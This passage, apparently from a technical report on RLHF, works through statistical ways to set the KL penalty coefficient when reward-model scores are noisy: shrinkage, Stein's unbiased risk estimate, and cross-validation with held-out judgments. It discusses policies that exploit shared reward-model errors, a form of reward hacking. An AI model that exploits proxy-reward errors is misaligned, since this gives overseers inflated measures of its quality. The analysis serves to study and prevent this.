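A small set of trusted ratings could give a better estimate of B. In the normal model, the average true reward given the score r is M + B(r − M), so B is the slope of a regression of true reward on score among responses to one prompt. Independent noise in the trusted ratings makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Unlike retraining, this regression detects shared errors if the trusted raters don't make them too. However, it needs better judgments than the ones the reward model learned from.

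### Noise that differs between prompts

The reliability B may also vary by prompt. Suppose scores have a total variance of 4 on both arithmetic and poetry prompts, with a noise variance of 0.5 for arithmetic and 2 for poetry. The reliabilities are then 0.875 and 0.5, and with β₀ = 0.1 the best coefficients are 0.114 and 0.2. If half the prompts are of each kind, the best single coefficient is 0.145, which achieves 93% of the improvement that two separate coefficients would. A single coefficient is a reasonable compromise here, but it does worse as the reliabilities move further apart. Two prompts with the same reliabilities as the two cities with the highest measured infection rates would need coefficients of about 8.5β₀ and 1.1β₀.

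A separate estimate of τ² for every prompt would be very noisy. The El Salvador analysis suggests pooling by assuming a common τ², estimating σ² for each kind of prompt, and setting β = β₀(1 + σ²/τ²) for each kind. Rescaling each prompt's rewards by its own B is probably easier to implement than varying β.

### Why the normalising constant cannot choose β

Since the tilted policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, it may seem possible to choose β by marginal likelihood and avoid estimating σ² altogether. With the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, the marginal likelihood would be the normalising constant

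Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)].

However, maximising Z does not work. The three responses used earlier have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Z is 2.2 at β = 1 and 8.3 at β = 0.5, and it grows without limit as β falls. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged at every β, but Z is then 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.5, and it rises toward 1 as β grows. Maximising Z therefore gives no penalty in the first case and an infinite penalty in the second, even though the choice between responses is the same.

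No choice of constant fixes this. The second derivative of log Z with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, which is never negative. So log Z is convex in 1/β and has its maximum at one end of the range. Maximizing Z therefore never selects a moderate β, unless the rewards are all equal and β is irrelevant.

The marginal likelihood for τ² avoided this because of its first term, which comes from the rule that a density must integrate to one over all possible data. The function exp(r/β) isn't a density over data, so it has no such term. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, cite earlier work showing that adding the missing factor is not justified in general. They conclude that this kind of setting can't be inferred jointly with everything else from the same data, so they use held-out data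 instead.

### What statisticians do about the learning rate

The setting that Lee and colleagues study is the learning rate of a Gibbs posterior, a distribution proportional to

prior · exp(−η · loss).

If the prior is the reference policy and the loss is minus the reward, this posterior is the tilted policy, with learning rate η = 1/β. Statisticians use η to make Bayesian inference safer when the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean assuming a noise variance of 1 when it is really 2. The ordinary posterior, with η = 1, is too narrow, and η = 1/2 corrects it exactly. Noisier data require a smaller η, which corresponds to a larger β.

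Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways to choose the learning rate η that don't require knowing how the model is wrong.

- SafeBayes goes through the data in order. At each step it measures how badly the posterior from the earlier points predicts the next one, averaging the log loss over the posterior. It picks the η between 0 and 1 with the smallest total loss.
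- The Holmes–Walker rule matches the average information gained from the real data to the gain expected if the model were correct. It measures information by how much the slope of the log posterior differs from that of the log prior. This measure grows with η², so the rule sets η to the square root of the expected gain over the actual gain.
- The Lyddon–Holmes–Walker rule matches the posterior's spread in large samples to that of a bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly reweights the data at random and refits. With a single parameter, η is the average curvature of the loss divided by the variance of its slope.
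- Bootstrap calibration, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data many times and computes a 95% credible region for each resample, meaning a region with 95% of the posterior probability. It adjusts η until about 95% of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.

One comparison used a linear regression that assumed constant noise, although the true noise depended strongly on one of the inputs. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 observations each.

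| Method | Learning rate | Coverage of 95% regions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.07 |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.07 |
| Holmes–Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.07 |
| Lyddon–Holmes–Walker | 2.45 | 38% | 0.07 |

Only bootstrap calibration reached the target coverage. With 400 observations its coverage was 95%, while the other three methods had coverage between 69% and 84%. All four methods had the same squared error, even though their learning rates differed by a factor of more than four. In this problem, the learning rate η affected the stated uncertainty but hardly affected the estimate.

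When the model was wrong about the quantity of interest, none of the methods helped. A misspecified logistic regression was used to estimate the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure that patients would notice. In the worst case with 400 patients, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 30% of the time under every method, and coverage fell as the sample grew. Shared reward errors pose the same difficulty, because responding less strongly to the data does not remove the error.

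Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a Gibbs posterior, the case closest to a tilted policy. Two of the rules need a differentiable loss, so they could use only bootstrap calibration and SafeBayes. In the most difficult setting with 400 patients, calibration gave η = 0.23 (β = 4.3) and its intervals covered the true value 96% of the time, while SafeBayes gave η = 0.97 (β = 1.04) and covered it 62% of the time. But calibration had more than twice the squared error in that setting, 0.187 against 0.080, though it had the smaller error in the mildest setting, 0.033 against 0.048. Good coverage and accurate estimates can therefore require different learning rates.

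Lee and colleagues set aside calibration data and compute a posterior distribution for η from it. They use one loss if the purpose is prediction and another if it is covering the best-fitting parameter value. In their simplest example, the prior for a mean is standard normal and the learning rate η acts as a shrinkage factor on the sample average. Suppose the true mean is 1 and four measurements with a noise variance of 1 average 1.5. With unlimited calibration data, their formulas give a best η of 0.63 for prediction and 1.15 for coverage. An η of 0.50 would make the estimate equal the true mean.

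Bootstrap calibration, the two matching rules and the coverage version of Lee and colleagues' method are designed to give calibrated uncertainty. SafeBayes and the prediction version of Lee and colleagues' method are designed to predict data well. None of them is designed to achieve high reward. Calibrated uncertainty makes sense for an unknown mean, which has a true value that an interval can contain or miss. A policy's probabilities describe how often it gives each response, and there is no single true response for them to cover. The most useful idea for choosing β is probably to use held-out data, with true reward as the criterion instead of coverage or log loss.

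Computation would also be a problem. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) found the existing methods very hard to apply to a model of how word meanings change over time. SafeBayes refits the model after every data point, which is infeasible with thousands of points and fits that take hours. Bootstrap calibration needs many refits for each candidate η, and the matching rules need quantities that are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Zafar and Nicholls instead chose the smallest η at which data simulated from the fitted model still passed a statistical check against the real data. This improved prediction over ordinary Bayesian inference in all their examples, but they say it is easy to construct cases where it fails.

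### Shrinkage in reward calibration and poverty relief

Empirical Bayes has already been applied to reward models for a different purpose. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) accounts for differences in how people use rating scales, since one rater's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a line for each rater that converts the model's scores into that person's ratings. It then moves each line's slope and offset toward the population average, keeping a fraction τ²/(τ² + V) of its original distance from that average, where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate.

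On PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries, Raj compared the options for 1,394 raters. One line for everybody gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Separate lines reduced the error to 23.7 points, and shrunken lines reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% less than with the single line. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.7%. Shrinkage began to help at about five ratings per person, while separate lines needed about 20 to match the single line. In a simulation matched to PRISM, having to estimate τ² raised the expected error by only 0.2%.

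Most of this gain is irrelevant to β. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error on PRISM by 7.5%, but a rater's offset cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The slopes are relevant, because multiplying a rater's rewards by a slope is equivalent to dividing β by that slope, but shrinking the slopes alone reduced the error by only 0.7%. Neither adjustment changes the ranking of a rater's responses as long as the slopes stay positive, and accuracy on pairs of responses was identical with and without shrinkage.

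Raj also reports a small reinforcement learning experiment in which the reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1 and above without the correction, but not with it. This is encouraging, though rescaling rewards also changes the effective β, so the benefit may not come from the shrinkage. However, when Raj trained reward models to score only the coherence of answers, shrinkage made predictions much worse for two of the four base models. A formula for predicting the gain was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of numerical ratings, but on a set of ordinal preferences it predicted 18% when the actual gain was 0.5%. The estimate of B above may fail in a similar way, because it relies on a similar normal model and would usually start from preference data.

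A result about poverty relief is closer to choosing a policy, because the shrinkage applies to a decision. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, considers a planner who divides a fixed budget among households using noisy estimates of their incomes. The loss is the squared gap between each household's income after the transfer and the poverty line. The usual rule treats the estimates as exact. Yamin proves that, under a mild technical condition, when this rule pays more than three households, multiplying all its transfers by a James–Stein factor lowers the expected loss whatever the true incomes are.

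In Yamin's example, five households have estimated incomes of 20, 35, 45, 60 and 100, the poverty line is 100 and the budget is 100. The usual rule pays them 45, 30, 20, 5 and 0. The James–Stein rule multiplies these amounts by 0.73, which keeps their order and leaves 27% of the budget unspent.

Yamin also tests an empirical Bayes rule that estimates the whole distribution of incomes and usually spends the full budget. In simulations based on nine African countries, with normal errors and noise four times as large as the signal, the rule achieved 15–30% of the loss reduction possible with perfect information. With actual income estimates from Mexico, whose errors need not be normal, it achieved only about 2% of the possible reduction on average.

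The James–Stein result depends on the squared loss, which penalises paying too much as well as too little. When Yamin penalised only underpayment, the James–Stein rule did slightly worse than the usual rule because it left money unspent, while the empirical Bayes rule still did better. Similarly, shrinking the rewards uniformly helps choose β only when moving too far from the reference is itself penalised, as it is when β₀ is positive.

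## Mathematical evidence: estimating a policy's true reward from the noisy reward it was trained on

An unbiased risk estimate uses the noisy scores that produced a policy to estimate its true reward, without the model of how true rewards vary that empirical Bayes needs. Developers can compute this estimate for several values of β and keep the best. The average proxy reward is unsuitable for this comparison because it overestimates the true reward. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, describes the same problem in regression, where the apparent error tends to be too low because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to check it. If the noise is normal, a short lemma gives the size of the bias, which developers can subtract from the average proxy reward.

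### Stein's lemma

Suppose a measurement z is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and g is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Stein's lemma is

E[(z − μ) · g(z)] = σ² · E[g′(z)].

The left side is the covariance between the measurement's error and g(z), which we can't calculate directly because μ is unknown. The right side requires only σ² and the slope of g at the observed measurement.

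The normal density φ satisfies (z − μ)φ(z) = −σ²φ′(z), so the left side equals −σ² times the integral of g · φ′. Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to g and changes the sign, which gives the right side. With several independent measurements, the lemma applies to each one with the others held fixed.

### Choosing a shrinkage factor with the lemma

Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, used this idea to estimate the squared error of almost any rule for estimating normal means. Statisticians call the result Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. For the rule that keeps a fraction b of each measurement, it takes a few lines to derive. Write the error bz − μ as (z − μ) − (1 − b)z and square it:

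(bz − μ)² = (1 − b)²z² − 2(1 − b) · z(z − μ) + (z − μ)².

The first term contains nothing unknown. By the lemma with g(z) = z, the product z(z − μ) averages σ², and so does the last term. Adding up N measurements, whose squares sum to S, gives

SURE(b) = (1 − b)²S + 2bNσ² − Nσ².

Keeping more of each measurement reduces the first term, which is the misfit to the data, and increases the second, which is the penalty for following the noise. The minimum is at

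1 − b = Nσ²/S.

Maximising the marginal likelihood gave the same formula as minimising SURE, with N where the James–Stein rule has N − 2. In *Excess Optimism*, Tibshirani and Rosset (2016) say that the connection between SURE and the James–Stein rule surprised them and seems not to be well known. The two shrinkage factors can differ noticeably in small samples, though the difference hardly matters with a thousand measurements. In the baseball example, where the rule shrinks toward the group mean, minimising SURE gives a factor of 17/19 = 0.89, compared with 15/19 = 0.79 for James–Stein, so each player keeps about a tenth of the distance from the mean instead of a fifth.

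Tibshirani and Rosset prove that choosing b this way gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements whenever there are at least five of them. This error exceeds that of the best fixed b by at most 4σ², however many measurements there are. They could not prove a similar result for ridge regression with correlated inputs, because the penalty that minimises SURE may jump when the data change slightly. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in their paper and gives new guarantees for any linear rule tuned by SURE, including ridge regression.

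### The bias as a sum of covariances

SURE is a special case of a more general result. Suppose an analyst fits estimates m_i to measurements z_i and then collects fresh measurements of the same true values. The squared error on the fresh measurements exceeds the squared error on the original ones by an average of

2 · Σ Cov(m_i, z_i).

The more closely each estimate follows its own measurement, the more the apparent error understates the true error. For a linear rule, the covariances between the measurements and their estimates add up to σ² times the sum of the weights each measurement has in its own estimate. Colin Mallows published this linear version in 1973 as the C_p formula. In ordinary regression the weights add up to the number of coefficients. In ridge regression they add up to less, because the penalty reduces each direction's contribution from one to a fraction.

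We can estimate the risk of a linear rule without assuming normal noise. *Risk Estimation Without Using Stein's Lemma* (2014) derives an unbiased risk estimate for linear image filters from only the noise's mean and variance. For other rules, the covariances depend on the whole noise distribution, and Stein's lemma lets us compute them when that distribution is normal. Efron extended the covariance formula to other measures of error in 2004. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) explains how to estimate the covariances by simulating data from a fitted model, refitting, and recording how much each estimate moves with its own data point.

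That article also shows that an unbiased estimate of error can be misleading for a particular fit. In 100 simulated datasets based on 200 transplant patients, the covariance method's typical error was 29% smaller than cross-validation's, but both methods tended to give lower estimates when the fit was worse. Methods of this kind estimate how well a procedure does on average, so they can't show whether a particular fit is unusually bad. This is acceptable for choosing β, because β is a setting of the procedure.

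### The true reward of a tilted policy

Rewards are easier to handle than squared errors because a policy's average reward is linear in the rewards. Suppose each response y to a prompt has a proxy reward r(y) equal to its true reward R(y) plus an error. The errors are independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ², and the true rewards can be anything. The derivation below relies on these assumptions and is not an established way to evaluate language models.

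The policy's average proxy reward exceeds its average true reward by

Σ π_β(y) · [r(y) − R(y)].

This would average to zero if the policy did not depend on the errors. The tilted policy does, so the average is the sum of the covariances between π_β(y) and r(y). By Stein's lemma, that sum equals σ² times the expected sum of the slopes ∂π_β(y)/∂r(y).

To find the slope, recall that π_β(y) is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) divided by Z. Raising r(y) by a small amount δ raises the numerator by a fraction δ/β, and raises Z by a fraction π_β(y) · δ/β. The slope is therefore

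π_β(y) · (1 − π_β(y))/β.

The probabilities sum to one, so the slopes sum to (1 − Σ π_β(y)²)/β. Subtracting the bias from the average proxy reward gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's true reward:

V(β) = Σ π_β(y) · r(y) − (σ²/β) · (1 − Σ π_β(y)²).

1 − Σ π_β(y)² is the probability that two independent samples from the policy are different responses. Long responses from a language model almost always differ, so the correction would be close to σ²/β. This agrees with the earlier normal case, in which the tilted policy's average proxy reward exceeds the reference's by (τ² + σ²)/β. Subtracting σ²/β leaves τ²/β, the improvement in true reward. This calculation assumes only that the errors are normal, whereas the earlier one assumed normal true rewards.

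Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove a related result without assuming normal noise. They study a learner that picks hypotheses with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−γ · loss). If the hypotheses are responses, the prior is the reference and the loss is the shortfall of the proxy reward from its upper limit, the tilted policy is the case γ = 1/β. Their theorem then gives the average overrating as

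β · I,

where I measures how strongly the sampled response depends on the errors, using KL divergence in both directions. Calculating I requires knowing how the policy would have changed under other draws of the errors. The normal assumption is useful because it replaces this unknown with a slope that developers can calculate from one set of scores.

### Why one prompt cannot choose β

The three responses used earlier have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1.

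| β | Average proxy reward | Correction | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At β = 1 the correction is larger than the apparent gain, so the policy looks worse than the reference. At β = 0.25 the estimate jumps to 1.54 because the policy now gives the third response 95% of the time. Small changes in the rewards would barely change the policy, so the slopes are small and the correction mostly disappears. The jump is not evidence that the third response is good. By β = 0.1 the estimate is the highest proxy reward, and anyone who chose β from this prompt alone would set it to zero.

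The estimate is still right on average, but at a low β that average depends on rare, extreme values. Suppose a different error had made the second response's proxy reward 1.73 instead of 1, a change of less than one standard deviation. At β = 0.25, the second and third responses would then be equally likely, the correction would be 2.00, and the estimate would fall from 1.54 to −0.14. The same change at β = 1 would raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.86. When β is small, most prompts have almost no correction and estimates that are too high, while a few prompts with nearly tied responses have corrections of up to about σ²/(2β).

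If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and σ is again 1, the estimate for one prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.9 at β = 1 and 4.5 at β = 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 would take about 80 prompts at β = 1 and 2,000 at β = 0.01. When β is small and each prompt has only a few responses, the variance of the average over n prompts is roughly proportional to 1/(nβ).

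At β = 0 the formula breaks down, because the policy jumps from one response to another and has no slope. *Compound Selection Decisions* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies Stein's lemma to decisions about which options to select. It shows that a sharp cut-off has no unbiased estimate of this kind, and that the variance of its smoothed estimate grows as the smoothing shrinks, as it does here when β shrinks.

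### Correlated and uneven errors

A reward model that overrates one answer will probably overrate a paraphrase of it too. Let C(y, y′) be the covariance between the errors on two responses. Changing one reward affects every probability in the policy, so the derivation now needs the slope of each π_β(y) with respect to each r(y′). For two different responses this slope is −π_β(y) · π_β(y′)/β. Multiplying the slopes by the covariances and adding them up gives a correction of

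(1/β) · [Σ π_β(y) · C(y, y) − Σ Σ π_β(y) · π_β(y′) · C(y, y′)],

where the double sum runs over all pairs of responses. The bracket is the error variance of a typical sampled response, minus the variance of the error averaged over the whole policy. It also equals half the average variance of the difference between the errors of two sampled responses. Tachella, Davies and Jacques (2024), in *UNSURE*, give the corresponding extension of SURE for images in which neighbouring pixels share noise.

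If every pair of errors has a correlation of one half, the correction is half as large. The estimate for the three responses at β = 1 would then be 0.73 instead of 0.40, and training would look better than keeping the reference.

Since only differences between errors matter, developers can badly overstate the noise by measuring it on raw scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For general chat, the scores for an accepted response had an average variance of 4.2 across the models, while the difference between the accepted and rejected responses had a variance of 2.4. For reasoning, the variances were 4.7 and 0.09. With independent errors the difference would have twice the variance of one score, so the relevant σ² is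 half the variance of the difference. Raw scores would overstate it about 3.6 times for chat and about a hundred times for reasoning. (Accepted and rejected responses are not two samples from the same policy, so the factors are only a rough guide.)

The average variances also hide large differences between prompts, and some individual responses are much noisier than others. One way to deal with uneven noise is to change the rewards before training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider an opponent who may distort the distribution of each reward but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If the reward of a response is normal with mean m and variance v, the worst case lowers it to

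m − v/(2β).

This reduction also has β in the denominator, but it changes the policy only if the variances differ between responses, in which case it moves probability away from the noisier ones. If every response has the same variance, all rewards fall equally and the policy stays the same, but its average proxy reward is still too high and needs correcting. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the opponent and the policy for simplicity, and note that the two could differ. If the variances are fixed in advance, the covariance formula still works for a policy trained on the lowered rewards, because subtracting a fixed amount from a reward doesn't change the slopes. Developers could therefore estimate whether lowering the rewards improves the true reward.

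### From the estimate to a coefficient

Suppose, as before, that the developers want to maximize E[R] − β₀ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). They can calculate the KL divergence exactly, so only the reward needs a correction. For each of many prompts, they could sample 16 responses from the reference policy, score them once, and treat them as the only possible responses. For each candidate β, they would compute the tilted probabilities, subtract the correction and the KL penalty from the average proxy reward under these probabilities, and average the results over the prompts. Trying another β takes only arithmetic, with no new training.

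In the normal case this leads back to empirical Bayes. If the scores have total variance s², the estimated improvement over the reference is

(s² − σ²)/β − β₀s²/(2β²),

which is highest at β = β₀s²/(s² − σ²). The ratio (s² − σ²)/s² is the estimate of the reliability B, so this is β₀/B again.

The two methods can give different coefficients when the true rewards are not normal. Suppose half of the reference's responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. Let σ² = 0.25 and β₀ = 0.1. The reliability is one half, so the normal formula gives β = 0.2, but the best coefficient is about 0.42. Once nearly all the policy's responses are correct, tilting further mainly selects favourable errors while the KL penalty keeps rising. Training at 0.2 achieves only 38% of the best improvement. Choosing the coefficient by the corrected reward, averaged over enough prompts,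 would give about 0.42, because this method does not depend on the shape of the distribution of true rewards. This is the strongest argument for preferring it to the normal empirical Bayes formula.

With 16 sampled responses, the KL divergence within the sample can't exceed log 16, or about 2.8, so the procedure can't assess policies with a much larger divergence. The formula for the slope also applies only to the tilted policy. If training stops early or the model can't represent the tilted policy, the actual policy would respond to reward errors differently.

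The estimate at the chosen β will also tend to be too high, even though the estimate at each fixed β is unbiased, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates brings back the optimizer's curse. Tibshirani and Rosset call this bias excess optimism and show that it also limits how much worse the chosen setting can be than the best one. The highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best setting's true value, so the average shortfall from choosing the wrong setting is no larger than the average overestimate. This argument needs only unbiased estimates, so it also applies to β. Developers can use the method to choose β, but they should measure the reward they report on other data.

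### Misjudging the noise variance

The correction is proportional to σ², so any error in σ² changes the estimate. For the three responses at β = 1, halving σ² raises the estimated true reward from 0.40 to 0.73, and doubling it lowers the estimate to −0.26. The reference policy's reward is 0.50, so an error in σ² can change which policy appears better.

The effect on the chosen coefficient depends on how noisy the scores really are. The table uses the normal case with a total variance of 4 and β₀ = 0.1. Each percentage is the share of the best possible improvement that developers would get with their chosen coefficient.

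| True σ² | Best β | If they halve σ² | If they double σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | β = 0.114, 97% | β = 0.2, 89% |
| 2 | 0.2 | β = 0.133, 75% | Keep the reference, 0% |
| 3 | 0.4 | β = 0.16, −125% | Keep the reference, 0% |

Underestimating the noise in a poor proxy does the same kind of harm as ignoring the noise, and overestimating it loses all the benefit of training.

An estimate of σ² could realistically be off by a factor of two. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models on a single response has a relative error of about 71%. Pooling many responses would reduce this error if they share the same σ², but it would not remove a systematic mistake, such as measuring the noise on raw scores.

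Work on image denoising gives some idea of how sensitive such methods are to errors in the noise level. *Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate* (2026) tests a SURE-based method with the noise's standard deviation misjudged by up to 20% in either direction. Most of the changes in image quality were small to moderate, but in one low-noise setting a 20% underestimate reduced quality by 2 decibels, or roughly 60% more squared error. Tachella and colleagues describe networks trained with SURE as better than those trained by cross-validation methods when the noise level is known, but brittle when the assumed level is wrong.

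Tachella and colleagues' own method avoids needing σ² by limiting how strongly, on average, the estimates can respond to the data. This works for images because most natural images have a lot of structure that noise lacks. If the true values are also normal and independent, the method can't distinguish them from noise, so it attributes all the variance to noise and estimates every value as zero. If rewards had the same distribution, the method would probably keep the reference policy however good the reward model was. The noise variance has to be estimated from another source, such as retrained reward models or trusted ratings.

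Using the correct σ² doesn't remove errors that every retrained model would repeat. The derivation assumes that the errors average zero for each response. If they don't, V(β) estimates the true reward plus the shared error. Suppose all the reward models overrate the third response by one point. The estimate then rises by the probability of giving that response, which is 0.10 for the reference, 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 0.25. The bias grows as β falls, so the estimate would favour a weaker penalty, which lets the policy exploit the error more.

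## Cross-validation: what has to be held out, and what it costs

Unlike empirical Bayes and unbiased risk estimates, cross-validation doesn't require a value for the noise variance σ². It does require data that weren't used for fitting, which are hard to find when choosing the KL coefficient.

### Leaving data out and predicting it

The simplest version splits the data once. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k equal parts, often five or ten, and fits the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error in predicting it. The analyst then averages the k errors. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each part is a single observation.

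Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, used leave-one-out to decide how far to shrink. Suppose an analyst has n measurements of one quantity and keeps a fraction b of their average. If t is the average divided by its standard error, and t² is above one, leave-one-out selects

b = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1/(n − 1)).

For large n, the cross-validation factor is close to 1 − 1/t², the factor that minimises SURE for a single average. With t = 2 and n = 20, cross-validation gives 0.74 and SURE gives 0.75.

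Stone also tried the method on a 14-player version of the baseball data, where it moved each player's rate 88% of the way to the overall average. The squared errors for the rest of the season totaled 0.0121, compared with 0.0146 for the James–Stein rule. This is weak evidence that cross-validation is better, because predicting the same average for every player gave 0.0120.

Cross-validation is also imprecise. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) describe its estimate of future error as nearly unbiased but often highly variable from sample to sample. In their simulations, switching to bootstrap methods helped about as much as enlarging the training set by 60%.

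### A shortcut for ridge regression

Leave-one-out seems to require a separate fit for every observation, but for ridge regression one fit is enough. Let a_i be the weight that observation i has in its own fitted value. The error in predicting that observation from all the others is then exactly

(y_i − fitted value)/(1 − a_i).

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, replace each a_i with the average weight ā, so their criterion is the average squared residual divided by (1 − ā)². They show that in large samples the penalty that minimises this criterion nearly minimises the expected prediction error. After one matrix decomposition, the analyst can calculate the criterion at any penalty with a short sum.

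Golub and colleagues also point out that leave-one-out fails when each coefficient has only one measurement. Leaving that measurement out removes all the information about the coefficient, so the prediction is zero and the error is the same at every penalty. Generalised cross-validation doesn't help if the measurements are equally informative, because every residual is (1 − b)z and dividing by 1 − b gives z whatever b is.

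Developers have the same problem when a reward model gives each response only one score. The baseball data didn't have this problem because each player had 45 at-bats, so leaving one out still left 44. Developers need a second score for the same responses.

### Held-out evidence about β

Prompts are the most obvious thing to hold out. Developers could train policies at several values of β, generate answers to prompts left out of training, and score them with the same reward model. This tests whether the policies' improvement carries over to new prompts, but it doesn't test the reward model. If the reward model overrates confident answers, it will overrate them on new prompts too. For a tilted policy, the average proxy reward never falls when β is lowered, so this test would always favour the smallest β.

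What developers have to hold out is judgments. The held-out score h of a response should equal its true reward plus an error that has nothing to do with the proxy reward. There are three realistic sources, and each can fail this requirement:

- **A reward model trained on separate preferences** has its own sampling errors, but it can still make the shared errors that retraining fails to reveal.
- **A stronger model acting as a judge** may understand the responses better, though it could still favour long or confident answers.
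- **People who did not label the original data** avoid errors that come from fitting a model. They can still be fooled by the same persuasive mistakes as the first annotators.

A five-fold version would divide the preference data into five parts and train the reward model on four of them. The developers would then train policies at each β and score the responses with a second reward model, fitted to the fifth part. The second model would be noisy because it has less data, but if its noise is independent, it makes the comparison less precise without favouring any β.

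### The condition that held-out scores can check

Let λ = 1/β. (In earlier sections λ was the ridge penalty.) The log-probability of a response under the tilted policy is log π_ref(y) + λr(y) − log Z, and its derivative with respect to λ is r(y) minus the policy's average proxy reward. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

dE[R]/dλ = Cov(R, r),

where the covariance is over the tilted policy's own responses. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same identity for any function of the response. Lowering β slightly raises the true reward as long as the higher-scoring responses, among those the policy now gives, tend to be better. If the true reward has a peak at some moderate β, the covariance there is zero. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove this condition for a related method that samples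 several responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr).

Suppose the three responses used earlier, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, so the reward model overrates the third by 2.

| β | Average true reward | Covariance with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 1.12 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.16 |

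With other rewards, the covariance can cross zero more than once, so it is safer to check a range of values than to stop at the first crossing.

If the penalty is also part of the goal, with weight β₀, lowering β has a cost. The KL divergence grows at the rate λ · Var(r), and setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

β = β₀ · Var(r)/Cov(R, r).

The ratio Cov(R, r)/Var(r) is the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward. In the normal case the slope equals the reliability B at every β, so the best coefficient is again β₀/B. In other cases the slope changes with β. In the earlier example where half of the reference's answers were correct, the slope is 0.5 under the reference but 0.24 at β = 0.42, which is why the best coefficient was 0.42 when the normal formula gave 0.2. Developers should measure the slope on responses from the policy they are considering, not only on responses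 from the reference.

In practice, the held-out score h replaces R. This adds a term to the covariance, Cov(h − R, r), which is zero if the held-out errors are uncorrelated with the proxy reward. But suppose the judge partly shares the reward model's mistake and gives the third response 1 instead of 0. The total covariance is then positive at every β, and choosing β by the judge's scores would lead to no penalty.

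Milder sharing also makes the chosen coefficient too small. As with retrained reward models, the shared error counts as signal.

The held-out judgments don't have to be numerical ratings. For two responses y and y′ sampled independently from the policy,

Cov(R, r) = ½ E[(R(y) − R(y′)) · (r(y) − r(y′))].

Developers can sample pairs of responses from the current policy, ask people which response is better, and check whether the one with the higher proxy reward still tends to win. They should weight each pair by the gap between its proxy rewards. When the weighted advantage of the higher-reward responses reaches zero, a policy with a slightly smaller β would no longer beat the current one in direct comparisons.

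### Reweighting samples from the reference

Measuring the covariance at some β seems to require a policy trained at that β. But developers can instead sample n responses from the reference and give response i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β)/Σ exp(r_j/β).

The estimated covariance for the prompt is

Σ w_i h_i r_i − (Σ w_i h_i) · (Σ w_i r_i),

which they can average over prompts. Another β requires new weights but no new responses or scores. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

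It works only if the sample contains the kinds of responses that the tilted policy would give. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, under conditions that often hold in large systems, the number of samples needed is roughly

exp(KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)).

This also applies to the normalised weights above. For the earlier policy with a KL divergence of log 1000, it takes about a thousand samples from the reference to see even one of the responses that the policy gives. The rule gives 20 samples per prompt at a divergence of 3 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), about 400 at 6 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. Using more prompts doesn't remove this requirement, because each prompt has its own normalising constant.

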